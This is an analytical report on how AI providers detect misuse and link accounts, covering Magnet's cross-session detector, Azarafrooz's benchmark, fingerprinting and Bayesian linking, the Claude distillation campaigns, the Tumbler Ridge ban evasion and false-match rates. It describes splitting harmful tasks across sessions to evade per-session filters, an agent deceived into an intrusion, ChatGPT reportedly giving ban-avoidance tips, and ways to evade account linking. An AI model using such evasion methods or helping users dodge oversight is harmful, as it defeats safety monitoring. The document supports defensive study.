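Criminals are hard to identify from what they write because many of the personal details in their conversations aren't their own. If a romance scammer writes as a lonely nurse from Surabaya, the extraction stage will produce a detailed profile of the fictional nurse. If he pastes in a victim's messages, the system may describe the victim instead. None of these tests used accounts that a provider had banned for misuse, so nobody has measured how often this would happen.

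Misusers are probably most at risk of being identified when their misconduct is connected to an ordinary career. An employee of a marketing firm who writes fake comments for a client may list his employer and job title on LinkedIn, and the users at the Iranian propaganda bodies told Claude their own employers and job titles. A hacker who also gives talks at security conferences is in a similar position, and his writing style might identify him too.

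The operator is harder to find as long as he writes only about parcels. But suppose he uses the same account to contest a parking fine he got in Ghent while unloading his DJ equipment for a wedding. He would then be easier to find, because there can't be very many wedding DJs in Ghent, and they advertise.

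## Whether activity spread over sessions and accounts can be joined

Our phishing operator could get his courier email in one session and his copied payment page in another, or use a separate account for each. The provider would then have to notice a scheme that isn't visible in any single session, and work out which accounts belong to the same person. Researchers have tested the first task in the laboratory, with fairly good results. Most of the evidence on the second comes from providers, who mainly publish their successes. However, OpenAI had to explain a failure after a school shooting in Canada.

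### Misuse that no single session shows

A chatbot without a memory feature starts each session with no record of earlier ones, and many safety filters also check only one session at a time. The user, however, can keep what he obtains from each session and combine it.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a harmful task across sessions helps an attacker. They gave nine models two tasks, preparing a phishing kit and making an incendiary weapon. They submitted each task in a single prompt, in steps within one conversation, and in steps each sent in a new session. An attempt counted as a success if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist. Across 1,080 attempts, the average success rate was 18.7% with a single prompt, 26% within one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were in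 separate sessions. Splitting up the task made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

These percentages are rough because a language model judge scored the attempts and made some odd decisions. One item on the phishing checklist was a login page without a "demo" label. The judge gave GPT-5.6 Sol this point in about a fifth of its attempts, even though that model never produced a login page. But such mistakes would explain the increase only if they were more common in the multi-session attempts.

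Hackers have used the same approach outside the laboratory. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out roughly 80–90% of an intrusion. The hackers had split the work into harmless-looking steps and convinced the agent, over many sessions, that it was doing authorized security testing.

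### How Magnet merges sessions

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a running list of what each user has obtained from the chatbot. It uses a catalog in which experts have broken down each known harm into the parts it requires. After each session, a language model reads the chatbot's answers and records which of these parts they contained. Magnet then merges the records from all the user's sessions.

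Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt and lets visitors ask a chatbot for hints. The chatbot shouldn't give anyone the whole solution, which consists of a room, a cabinet, the hiding place of a key, and a password. One visitor talks to it in three sessions, and in Tuesday's session asks only about the café.

| Session | Room | Cabinet | Key | Password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
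| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The merged row has a 1 wherever any session has a 1. Magnet flags the user when the merged list covers a large enough fraction of any harm in the catalog:

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n, \qquad \text{flag if } \frac{|V \cap T|}{|T|} \ge \tau$$

Here each *v* is the record of one session, *V* is the merged list, *T* is the set of parts that a harm requires, and *τ* is a threshold the provider chooses. With a threshold of 75%, Magnet would flag the treasure hunter on Wednesday, even though no single session contained more than half of the solution.

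If a detector averaged a suspicion score over all sessions, the average would have fallen on Tuesday. In Magnet, harmless sessions have no effect, and a repeated request for the cabinet is counted only once.

Magnet reads the model's answers rather than the user's prompts because users can easily lie about why they want something. Our operator can call his copied payment page a website migration, but he still needs the model to produce a working page. A human reviewer can also check the flag easily, because it names the harm and lists the parts of it the user has obtained.

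### What the test on 336 scenarios found

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One detector judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and gave a single verdict on them. All three used the same language model. The harmless scenarios apparently came from WildChat and failed attack attempts.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
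|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Isak and Dressman don't state Magnet's precision, but it can be calculated from recall and F1, because F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. All the percentages fit a test with 168 attacks and 168 other cases. On such a test, judging sessions separately would have caught 75 attacks with three false flags, the compressed history 121 with seven, and Magnet 126 with six.

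Looking across sessions helped a great deal, and the choice between the two methods mattered much less. Magnet led the compressed history by five attacks and one false flag, and a slightly different set of scenarios could have reversed that lead.

In a second experiment, meant to show a clearer difference, Isak and Dressman took 100 attacks and repeated the messages from one session up to 25 times to crowd the important messages out of the compressed history. The recall of the detector using that history fell from 59% to 43% overall, but reached 71% when the messages were repeated 15 times. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%. Repetition can't remove anything from Magnet's merged list, so its recall should have stayed the same if the model had read the sessions consistently. The variation suggests that differences of ten points may be noise.

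If some of the "harmless" cases were failed attacks, the false positives also need careful interpretation, because a provider would probably want to know about a user who tried to build a phishing kit and got only a third of it.

### A second benchmark, with harder innocent cases

Azarafrooz's benchmark, from April 2026, covers a slightly different situation, in which someone manipulates a company's AI agents over many sessions. It has two sets, each with 26 attacks, 14 plainly innocent histories and 14 innocent histories that resemble attacks. For the second set, a language model reworded suspicious sessions until a judge that saw one session at a time accepted them or the model ran out of attempts.

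| What the detector reads | Attacks found, original wording | Attacks found, reworded | Innocent lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The whole log at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A shortlist of 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The detector with the perfect score in the first row also flagged most of the lookalikes and three of the 14 plainly innocent histories, which makes its score less impressive. All three detectors did much worse on lookalikes than Isak and Dressman's detector did on its harmless cases. Fourteen histories is a small sample, but a provider has many customers whose work resembles an attack, such as security testers and system administrators.

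Reading the whole log worked no better than reading one session at a time, even though the log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window. On the reworded set, the whole-log detector found five attacks that the single-session judge missed, but it missed six that the judge caught. A few bad sessions apparently looked like minor irregularities among dozens of harmless ones. Together, the two detectors would have found 19 attacks, as many as the shortlist found by itself.

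The compressed history in Isak and Dressman's test was a version of Azarafrooz's shortlist, with 20 messages instead of 50. The shortlist method came first on Azarafrooz's benchmark and second on Isak and Dressman's, so each method did best on the test its inventors designed. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on a third party's data, or on the histories of users a provider has banned.

### Why detection across sessions depends on knowing the user

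Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on only two harms. It can find only harms that an expert has already broken down into parts, so it would miss a new kind of scheme until someone added it to the catalog. The simulated attacker in their tests used a single user ID throughout and did not try to avoid Magnet.

The user ID matters most for a provider. If our operator splits his work between two accounts, Magnet keeps two incomplete lists and may flag neither. The opposite mistake can happen when a business customer sends all its users' requests without user identifiers. Magnet would then treat thousands of people as one user, whose list would soon include the parts of nearly everything.

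The list also never gets shorter. A web designer who has used the same account for three years will have collected login pages, email templates and hosting instructions for legitimate reasons. WildChat users have only a few conversations each on average, so the test couldn't measure how often this would lead to a false flag. A provider could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then avoid being flagged by waiting for earlier entries to expire before continuing.

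OpenAI looks beyond single sessions but hasn't published comparable figures. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), some risks emerge only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several, and its human reviewers consider a user's behavior over time. OpenAI can extend such a review to a user's other accounts only after identifying those accounts.

### How metadata links accounts

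Two accounts may share an IP address, a device, a payment card, a phone number or a daily rhythm. The value of each match depends on how often it occurs when two accounts belong to one person, and how often it occurs when they belong to strangers. Investigators can combine the matches with Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)}{P(\text{different} \mid s_1,\dots,s_n)} = \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(s_i \mid \text{same})}{P(s_i \mid \text{different})}$$

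The left side is the provider's odds, after seeing the signals *s*, that the accounts have the same owner. These equal the odds before seeing the signals, multiplied by one ratio for each signal.

In an invented example, a provider starts with odds of 1 to 100,000 that a new account belongs to a certain banned user. The two accounts share an IP address, which would be true of half of returning users but only one stranger in 1,000, so this match multiplies the odds by 500. They also have the same browser setup, which would be true of 60% of returning users but only one stranger in 2,000, so this match multiplies the odds by another 1,200. The odds that it's the same person are now 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

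The formula assumes that the signals are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the IP address belongs to a university whose computer rooms have identical machines. Among strangers at that address, one in ten may have the same browser setup, so the second ratio is only 6. The odds are then 3 to 100, a probability of about 3%. The provider has the same two matches as before, but it should now conclude that they probably come from two students.

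The browser setup in this example is a *fingerprint*. A browser sends websites its version, language, time zone and screen size, and a site can also test which fonts a device has and how its graphics chip draws a shape. Engineers often measure how identifying such a detail is in bits, as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of browsers that have it. A detail found in one browser in eight provides three bits, and 20 bits would single out about one browser in a million. The bits for different details can be added together only if the details are independent. A phone's model largely determines its screen size, so adding the bits for both would count much of the same evidence twice.

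To be useful, a fingerprint also has to stay the same over time. An exact version number distinguishes people better than "a recent version of Chrome", but it changes with the next update. If a banned user returns the same evening, a detailed fingerprint may still match. After six months, only the coarse details may still match, and thousands of other people share those.

Fewer people share a payment card than an IP address, and cards change less often, so a shared card is usually much stronger evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. But families also share cards, and several thieves may buy the same stolen one. Phone numbers would help too, but a chat user may never have given one. According to an OpenAI help page, opening an account does not require phone verification, although getting a first API key does. The company allows three accounts per phone number and does not let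 people reuse an email address from an account it disabled for a violation.

Similar login times are weak evidence that the same person runs two accounts, because many strangers log in at nine in the morning. But if 200 accounts all start and stop within the same few seconds, day after day, one program is probably running them. Social networks look for this kind of synchronized activity to find fake accounts.

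Once a provider has scored the pairs, it can link any two accounts whose score is above a threshold and treat each connected group as a cluster. This can join two accounts that have nothing directly in common, if one shares a card with a third account and the other shares a device with it. But one bad link can merge two unrelated groups, for example if the shared device is a computer in a public library. If the provider then applied Magnet to the whole cluster, it would add together the histories of unrelated people.

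### The accounts that copied Claude

The largest published case of account linking by an AI provider involves distillation, which here means training one company's model on the outputs of another's. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a specific company with high confidence.

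| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

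Anthropic also cites matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of the campaign's traffic to it within 24 hours.

The payments and timing are good evidence that the accounts worked together, but they don't show who controlled the accounts. To work that out, Anthropic relied heavily on "request metadata", but it doesn't explain what this contained. It may have included a work email address or a familiar username that someone left in a field the software sent automatically. If Anthropic did trace accounts to specific researchers, this is one of the clearest cases of a provider identifying individuals from its own records. But it published neither their names nor the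 records, so outsiders can't check.

The companies made their accounts harder to link by using resellers, which sell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. A shared card or server might therefore show only that two accounts used the same reseller. Anthropic also needed the content of the requests to tell the customers apart. It describes variations of a single prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

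Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its accusations have some outside support. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. But OpenAI is also a competitor, and its account doesn't cover Moonshot or MiniMax.

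The case suggests that a provider can find very large operations. The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, and their owners needed so much output that they could hardly avoid repeating themselves. Our operator has six accounts and sends a few prompts a week, so he creates no comparable pattern.

### The second account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. OpenAI staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not alert the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. CP24 (2026), a Canadian news channel, reported two weeks later that she had evaded the ban with a second account.

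O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the details in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that the company has a system for recognizing people who return after a ban, including a ban for violent activity. The system did not catch this account. OpenAI discovered it only after the attacker's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

Finding the account was easier after the attack, because OpenAI was looking for one known person. Before it, OpenAI's system had to compare a stream of new accounts with everyone it had banned. Still, Van Rootselaar doesn't seem to have hidden very carefully. Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* that the second account used her real name, as OpenAI "appeared to admit" in the letter. O'Leary's wording is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it, since OpenAI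 might have found the account through an email address that it connected with the name. If both accounts did use her full name, which is unusual, even a crude comparison should have produced a match for someone to check.

Families of the victims have sued OpenAI and dispute that she evaded anything. According to Harrison Dupré, their lawsuits quote a customer service message telling people with deactivated accounts that they can register again immediately with a different email address, and that even a variant of the old address that delivers to the same inbox will count as a new account. A provider can usually recognize such variants by removing the added part, so accepting them would be a basic gap if the sign-up system was the only check.

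The message may not have been meant for banned users. The part the lawsuits quote refers to the time since "the deletion", and one version of an OpenAI help page gives similar advice to people who deleted their own accounts. A newer version distinguishes them from people whose accounts OpenAI deactivated. It's also unclear whether Van Rootselaar ever saw the advice.

Her conversations may also have pointed to her earlier ban. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a claim by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave her tips on avoiding another ban. Asking for such tips strongly implies an earlier ban, and a classifier could look for these requests without any metadata. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine does not describe its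 sources, so the claim needs some caution.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI maintains it did not know of the second account before the shooting. The case shows that OpenAI's system could miss someone its staff had already reviewed for violent content. OpenAI has not published how many banned users it catches when they return, so we can't tell from this case whether such failures are rare. It also hasn't published which signals its system compares or what the two accounts had in common.

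### What providers have changed

In her letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve how it detects returning users, prioritizing the most dangerous, and regularly review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence. She also wrote that the company would have referred the first account to the police under its new rules. By April 2026, OpenAI's stated policy was that it may extend a ban to a user's other accounts and take steps to stop the person from opening new ones.

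Linking a person's accounts matters less if the police already know about that person. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that the company made more than 200 referrals between July and September but gave no figure for any earlier quarter. In one case, OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian user to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The police arrested a farmer whom they accused of planning to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

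OpenAI also uses account links that families create. Parents can connect their account to their teenager's, and in July 2026 the company announced that it would notify these parents if the teenager breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). A parent can then watch for the teenager opening a new account in a way that OpenAI can't.

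OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to reporting how many accounts it bans or how many banned users it later recognizes. Without the second figure, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the promised improvements to its system worked.

After the copying campaigns, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which were the most common routes for opening fraudulent accounts.

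### What providers share with each other

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Another provider can search its own records for an indicator, such as a server address, without receiving anyone's conversations.

Companies also pass on leads about particular operations. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that produced posts on both sides of divisive American political issues. OpenAI banned the accounts after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic found the author of the fake Kenyan tweets after a warning from OpenAI.

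All these examples involve organized operations, and in none of them does one AI company give another a list of individuals it has banned, which is what Feldman and colleagues propose for biological tools. If OpenAI bans our phishing operator, he can probably open a Claude account the same day, unless an investigator considered six accounts and some courier emails serious enough to alert a colleague at Anthropic.

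## How often a match would be wrong

When a provider searches its new accounts for our phishing operator, nearly all of them belong to innocent people. Even if the system rarely mistakes an innocent person for the operator, it checks so many innocent people that most of its matches can still be wrong.

### Why rare targets make false matches common

Suppose a provider compares *N* new accounts with the ones it has banned, and a share *π* of the new accounts belong to banned users. The system recognizes a share *r* of these returning users (its recall) and wrongly matches a share *f* of everyone else (its false positive rate). It then produces *πrN* true matches and *(1−π)fN* false ones. *N* cancels out of the precision:

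$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

When banned users are rare, 1−*π* is close to 1, so most matches are correct only if *f* is smaller than *π* times *r*. With one banned user in 10,000 accounts and a recall of 17%, the system would have to wrongly match fewer than about one innocent person in 60,000 for most matches to be correct.

Patel and colleagues measured both rates for PromptPrint, their attempt to recognize WildChat users from single prompts. The table applies those rates to 1,000,000 new accounts, 100 of which belong to banned users.

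| Share of strangers wrongly matched | True matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Going from the loosest threshold to the strictest removes 99% of the false matches, but also 86% of the true ones. That leaves two true matches, and even that number is uncertain because it is based on a recall of 2.3%, give or take 1.6 points between rounds of testing.

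A real provider might do worse, because PromptPrint compared each stranger with only about 828 known users, and a longer list contains more people whom a newcomer might happen to resemble. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If false matches grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, an innocent newcomer would match an average of 1.4 of those accounts even at the strictest threshold. The true figure could be lower, because many of those accounts probably contain too few prompts to compare, and a provider could wait until a new account had produced more than one prompt.

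Isak and Dressman built Magnet to detect harmful tasks split across sessions. Judging by its published scores, it wrongly flagged six of 168 harmless scenarios, or about 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were building something harmful, then among a million users Magnet would catch 75 of the 100 misusers and flag about 35,700 innocent people. Only about 0.2% of its flags would be right.

The rate for ordinary users may be lower than 3.6%, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks. But the test is too small to show how much lower. When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. So even if 84 of the harmless scenarios came from ordinary users and Magnet wrongly flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. For half of Magnet's flags to be right, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one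 innocent user in 13,000. Isak and Dressman would need to test it on about 40,000 innocent users without a single error to show a rate that low.

### A claim that rare matches can be reliable

Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic. Written with the same symbols, their version of the formula separates two kinds of wrong guess:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi(r+m)+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here *r* is still recall. The false match rate (FMR), *m*, covers cases where a person has a match among the candidates but the system picks someone else. The false positive identification rate (FPIR), *f*, covers cases where a person has no match but the system picks a candidate anyway. Linking our operator to another criminal's banned account counts toward FMR, while linking an honest newcomer to any banned account counts toward FPIR.

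The researchers estimated these rates on Reddit profiles by searching 10,000 candidates for 5,000 people who had a match among them and 5,000 who did not. Using the formula, they calculated that recall would still be at least 9% at 90% precision if only one query in 10,000 had a match. If this is right, a provider could recognize about one in eleven returning users even when they were that rare, and about one in ten of the matches it made would be wrong.

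If a hundred out of a million queries have a match and the system finds 9% of those matches, it makes nine correct guesses. At 90% precision, it can make only one wrong guess. Its FPIR therefore has to be about one in a million, even if it never confuses two people who are both among the candidates.

A test with 5,000 unmatched people can't measure a rate that small. One wrong guess among them would have put FPIR at 1 in 5,000 and precision at about 4%. The 9% recall must therefore come from a threshold at which the system made no wrong guesses about these people, so FPIR in the formula is exactly zero. *π* then cancels out, and the same data would give 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one query in a billion had a match.

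With no errors in 5,000 cases, the true FPIR could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. The table gives the precision at that rate, assuming 9% recall and no mix-ups between people who have a match.

| Queries that have a match | Precision if FPIR is 6 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 60% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |

The experiment is good evidence that the method works when matches are fairly common. If only one in 10,000 profiles had a match, the method's precision could be above 90% or below 2%. Settling this would have required testing about three million unmatched profiles without a wrong guess.

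Lermen and colleagues warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are rare, and that repeating the attack often enough to fix this would cost too much. The 9% comes from a simpler version of their best system, because they couldn't do the calculation for the best system itself, which ranks its guesses by comparing them with each other.

Lermen and colleagues' appendix gives a reason to doubt the simpler version. When they ranked all the queries by how similar the closest candidate was, people with a true match were hardly more common near the top than in a random order. Someone with no match usually had a lookalike among the candidates who scored about as high. The simpler version also uses a language model to choose among the 15 closest candidates, but the model is instructed to answer with a candidate's number, so it can't answer that none of them fits. They don't explain how the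 system could still identify 450 people correctly without making a guess about any of the 5,000 who had no match.

### How more evidence helps

A second signal can make a weak match more reliable if the two signals produce errors on different people. At PromptPrint's loosest threshold, a provider would get 17 true matches and 10,000 false ones. Suppose it then keeps only the accounts that share a device fingerprint with the banned account. If 60% of returning users pass this check but only one stranger in 1,000 does, about ten true and ten false matches remain, and precision rises from 0.2% to 50%. Another check of the same quality would leave about six true matches and almost certainly no false ones.

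This works only if the signals are independent. A system that compares writing will tend to mistake people for each other if they share a first language, a school or an employer, and these people are also more likely to share networks and types of computer. If one in 20 of the people wrongly matched passed the device check, 500 false matches would remain alongside the ten true ones, and precision would be about 2%. Asking a second language model to read the same prompts is an even weaker check, because the same clues will mislead both models.

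Human reviewers can also remove false matches, but there may be too many flags to read. Suppose reviewers go through Magnet's 35,800 flags and uphold 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. They would uphold flags on 68 misusers and about 1,800 innocent people, and at ten minutes per flag the work would take 6,000 hours. Reviewers are most useful when they look at evidence that the system didn't use. If they see only that two accounts write alike, they will probably uphold the match.

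Searching fewer people often reduces false matches. Suppose all 100 banned users are among 10,000 new accounts that have asked for a copy of a payment page, and the provider searches only those. PromptPrint's strictest threshold would then give about two true matches and one false one. Company investigators regularly benefit from this because they usually start from a tip or an account that already looks suspicious. Their success doesn't show that the same methods would work on everyone who signs up.

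A few signals are specific enough to use on everybody. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, and 12,614 of them came from images that matched known ones. Software computes a code from each uploaded image and looks it up in a database of codes from known images, where an innocent photo's code will almost never appear. Finding a user's seven tweets word for word on X is similarly strong evidence, but a person's writing style is less distinctive.

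### When the match is right but the conclusion is wrong

A provider can link two accounts correctly and still blame the wrong person. If a teenager uses his mother's account to write scam emails, the name, the payment card and most of the writing are hers. If a thief takes over an account, the name and years of harmless history are still the owner's, so the records identify the victim rather than the thief.

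People whose work resembles misuse are also at risk. In November 2026 ChatGPT users complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts, including shared team accounts and subscriptions costing $200 a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. One user was reportedly enrolled in an OpenAI access program for cybersecurity specialists (VPNLab, *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro*, 2026). If so, OpenAI may have banned someone for the kind of work it had approved. But OpenAI hadn't explained the closures, and another user suspected the cause was logging in through VPN servers in different countries.

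Harmless conversations can look malicious, because novelists ask for ransom notes for their plots and people boast, joke and rehearse arguments they will never have. A single conversation may not show whether the user means harm. The rest of the history can help, for example if the user was working on the novel's previous chapter last week, although a criminal can also claim to be writing a novel.

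Someone may also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that resembled North Korean hackers' work, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Planting clues in a chat log is much easier. Anyone who has received our operator's courier email can paste it and the address of his payment page into a new account. A provider that links accounts by their content would then attribute the new account to him. Providers should give more weight to evidence that an outsider can't easily copy, such as a payment card or a login cookie.

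### What bans and appeals show

Providers mostly don't report an error rate for account linking or attribution. The closest substitute is the number of bans they reverse on appeal, which Anthropic publishes every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 |
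| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic reported that 4.2% of appeals against bans succeeded in late 2024, about 3% in early 2025 and 3.3% in late 2025. In the following period, the share rose to 10.6%, as bans and appeals each rose about eightfold and reversals rose 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less accurate, one faulty rule may have caught thousands of people at once, or the reviewers may have become more lenient.

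The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans in that period, but that probably understates the share that were wrong, because only 3.5% of the banned users appealed. If the rest had been wrongly banned as often as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That figure is probably far too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, and someone running a thousand fake accounts won't appeal the bans.

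Not all these bans were for misuse, since Anthropic also bans accounts that people create from unsupported countries or that break its other terms. In October 2026 several Russian passport holders, one of them a paying subscriber in New Zealand, complained that Anthropic had suspended them after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason, so it is unclear whether these suspensions were mistakes or policy.

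OpenAI publishes less information about its errors. In its EU transparency report for 2024, it answers the question about error rates by describing its procedures. Human reviewers typically identify the violations that can lead to a ban, internal experts check the reviewers' work, and a human handles appeals. The complaint figures for 2025, in spreadsheets that accompany OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, cover only the EU. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so it would be hard to work out an error rate for bans alone.

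One of the best-documented wrongful bans involved a false link between accounts. In November 2026 Google disabled the account of a developer called Noah while he was trying to verify his identity for Antigravity, its AI coding tool. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google accused him in its notice of using the account together with several others to break its rules, and suggested that a bot might have created it. Noah later said that activating a trial after leaving the account idle for a long time had set off the fraud detection. It was a secondary account, so he did have more than one, as many honest people do.

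Google restored Noah's account within a day. It called the ban "a mistake on our part" that had nothing to do with his use of AI, and said such false positives were rare. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) points out that Noah had a post with millions of views and the attention of someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only an appeal form.

Counting reversals misses many errors because wrongly banned people often don't appeal, or appeal and lose. Opening a new account may be easier than appealing. Anthropic's appeal form works only for users who can log in to the banned account, so it doesn't help people who have lost their account to a thief. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" tell users why it acted, and users can't easily rebut an accusation if they don't know what it is. In the November closures, some users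 said OpenAI had rejected their appeals within minutes. Meta's automated moderation has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and appeals there often go to another AI system, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

Independent reviewers also have trouble checking whether a suspension was correct. The Appeals Centre settles disputes between users and platforms in the EU. In the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms were "unable or unwilling" to give it the content behind the suspension, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

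Reversals can also overstate errors, since a persuasive criminal may win an appeal and a company may forgive a real violation. Still, the error rate among appealed decisions can be high. According to the European Commission, online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed. That figure covers posts as well as accounts, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI provider bans the wrong person.

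### How certain a provider should be

How much certainty a provider needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose acting against a guilty person prevents an amount of harm *b*, acting against an innocent one causes harm *h*, and the provider thinks the person is guilty with probability *p*. Acting does more good than harm if

$$p>\frac{h}{h+b}$$

If wrongly banning a user is as bad as leaving a phisher active, the provider should be more than 50% sure that the user is a phisher before banning them. It should be more than 99% sure before publicly accusing someone if accusing an innocent person is 99 times as bad as failing to expose a guilty one.

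A provider can justify a ban on less evidence if it can easily undo the ban, and it can often do something milder first. Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini and then disables only that service, leaving their email and photos alone. It is also expanding text-message verification so that more people can recover suspended accounts themselves. A check like this takes an honest user a minute, so it makes sense even when most people who have to complete it are innocent.

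A report to the police can do much more damage to an innocent person, but it may also save a life. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a Korean news report (박, 2026), OpenAI may alert the police if its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The provider doesn't need to be sure that the user will carry out the threat, because the police can look for evidence the provider doesn't have.

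In a Florida case that OpenAI reported to the FBI, a 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The sheriff's office received two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, and officers went to see the woman. She had saved many screenshots of threatening and harassing messages from him, according to *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These confirmed the threat independently of what he had told ChatGPT. The police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to three felonies. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none.

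Cases without such support are harder to judge. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes the arrest report from another Florida case. According to that report, Claude's safety systems flagged a woman's alleged threats against a sheriff's office, and a person then reviewed them. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she now faces a second-degree felony charge. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and criticizes the company for publishing no threshold for either. OpenAI has published a threshold, but *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown of its more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so we don't know how many were false alarms.

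A public accusation requires the most certainty because the provider can't undo it. If the provider wrongly names someone as a hacker and later publishes a correction, employers will still find the accusation online.

### Authorship evidence in court

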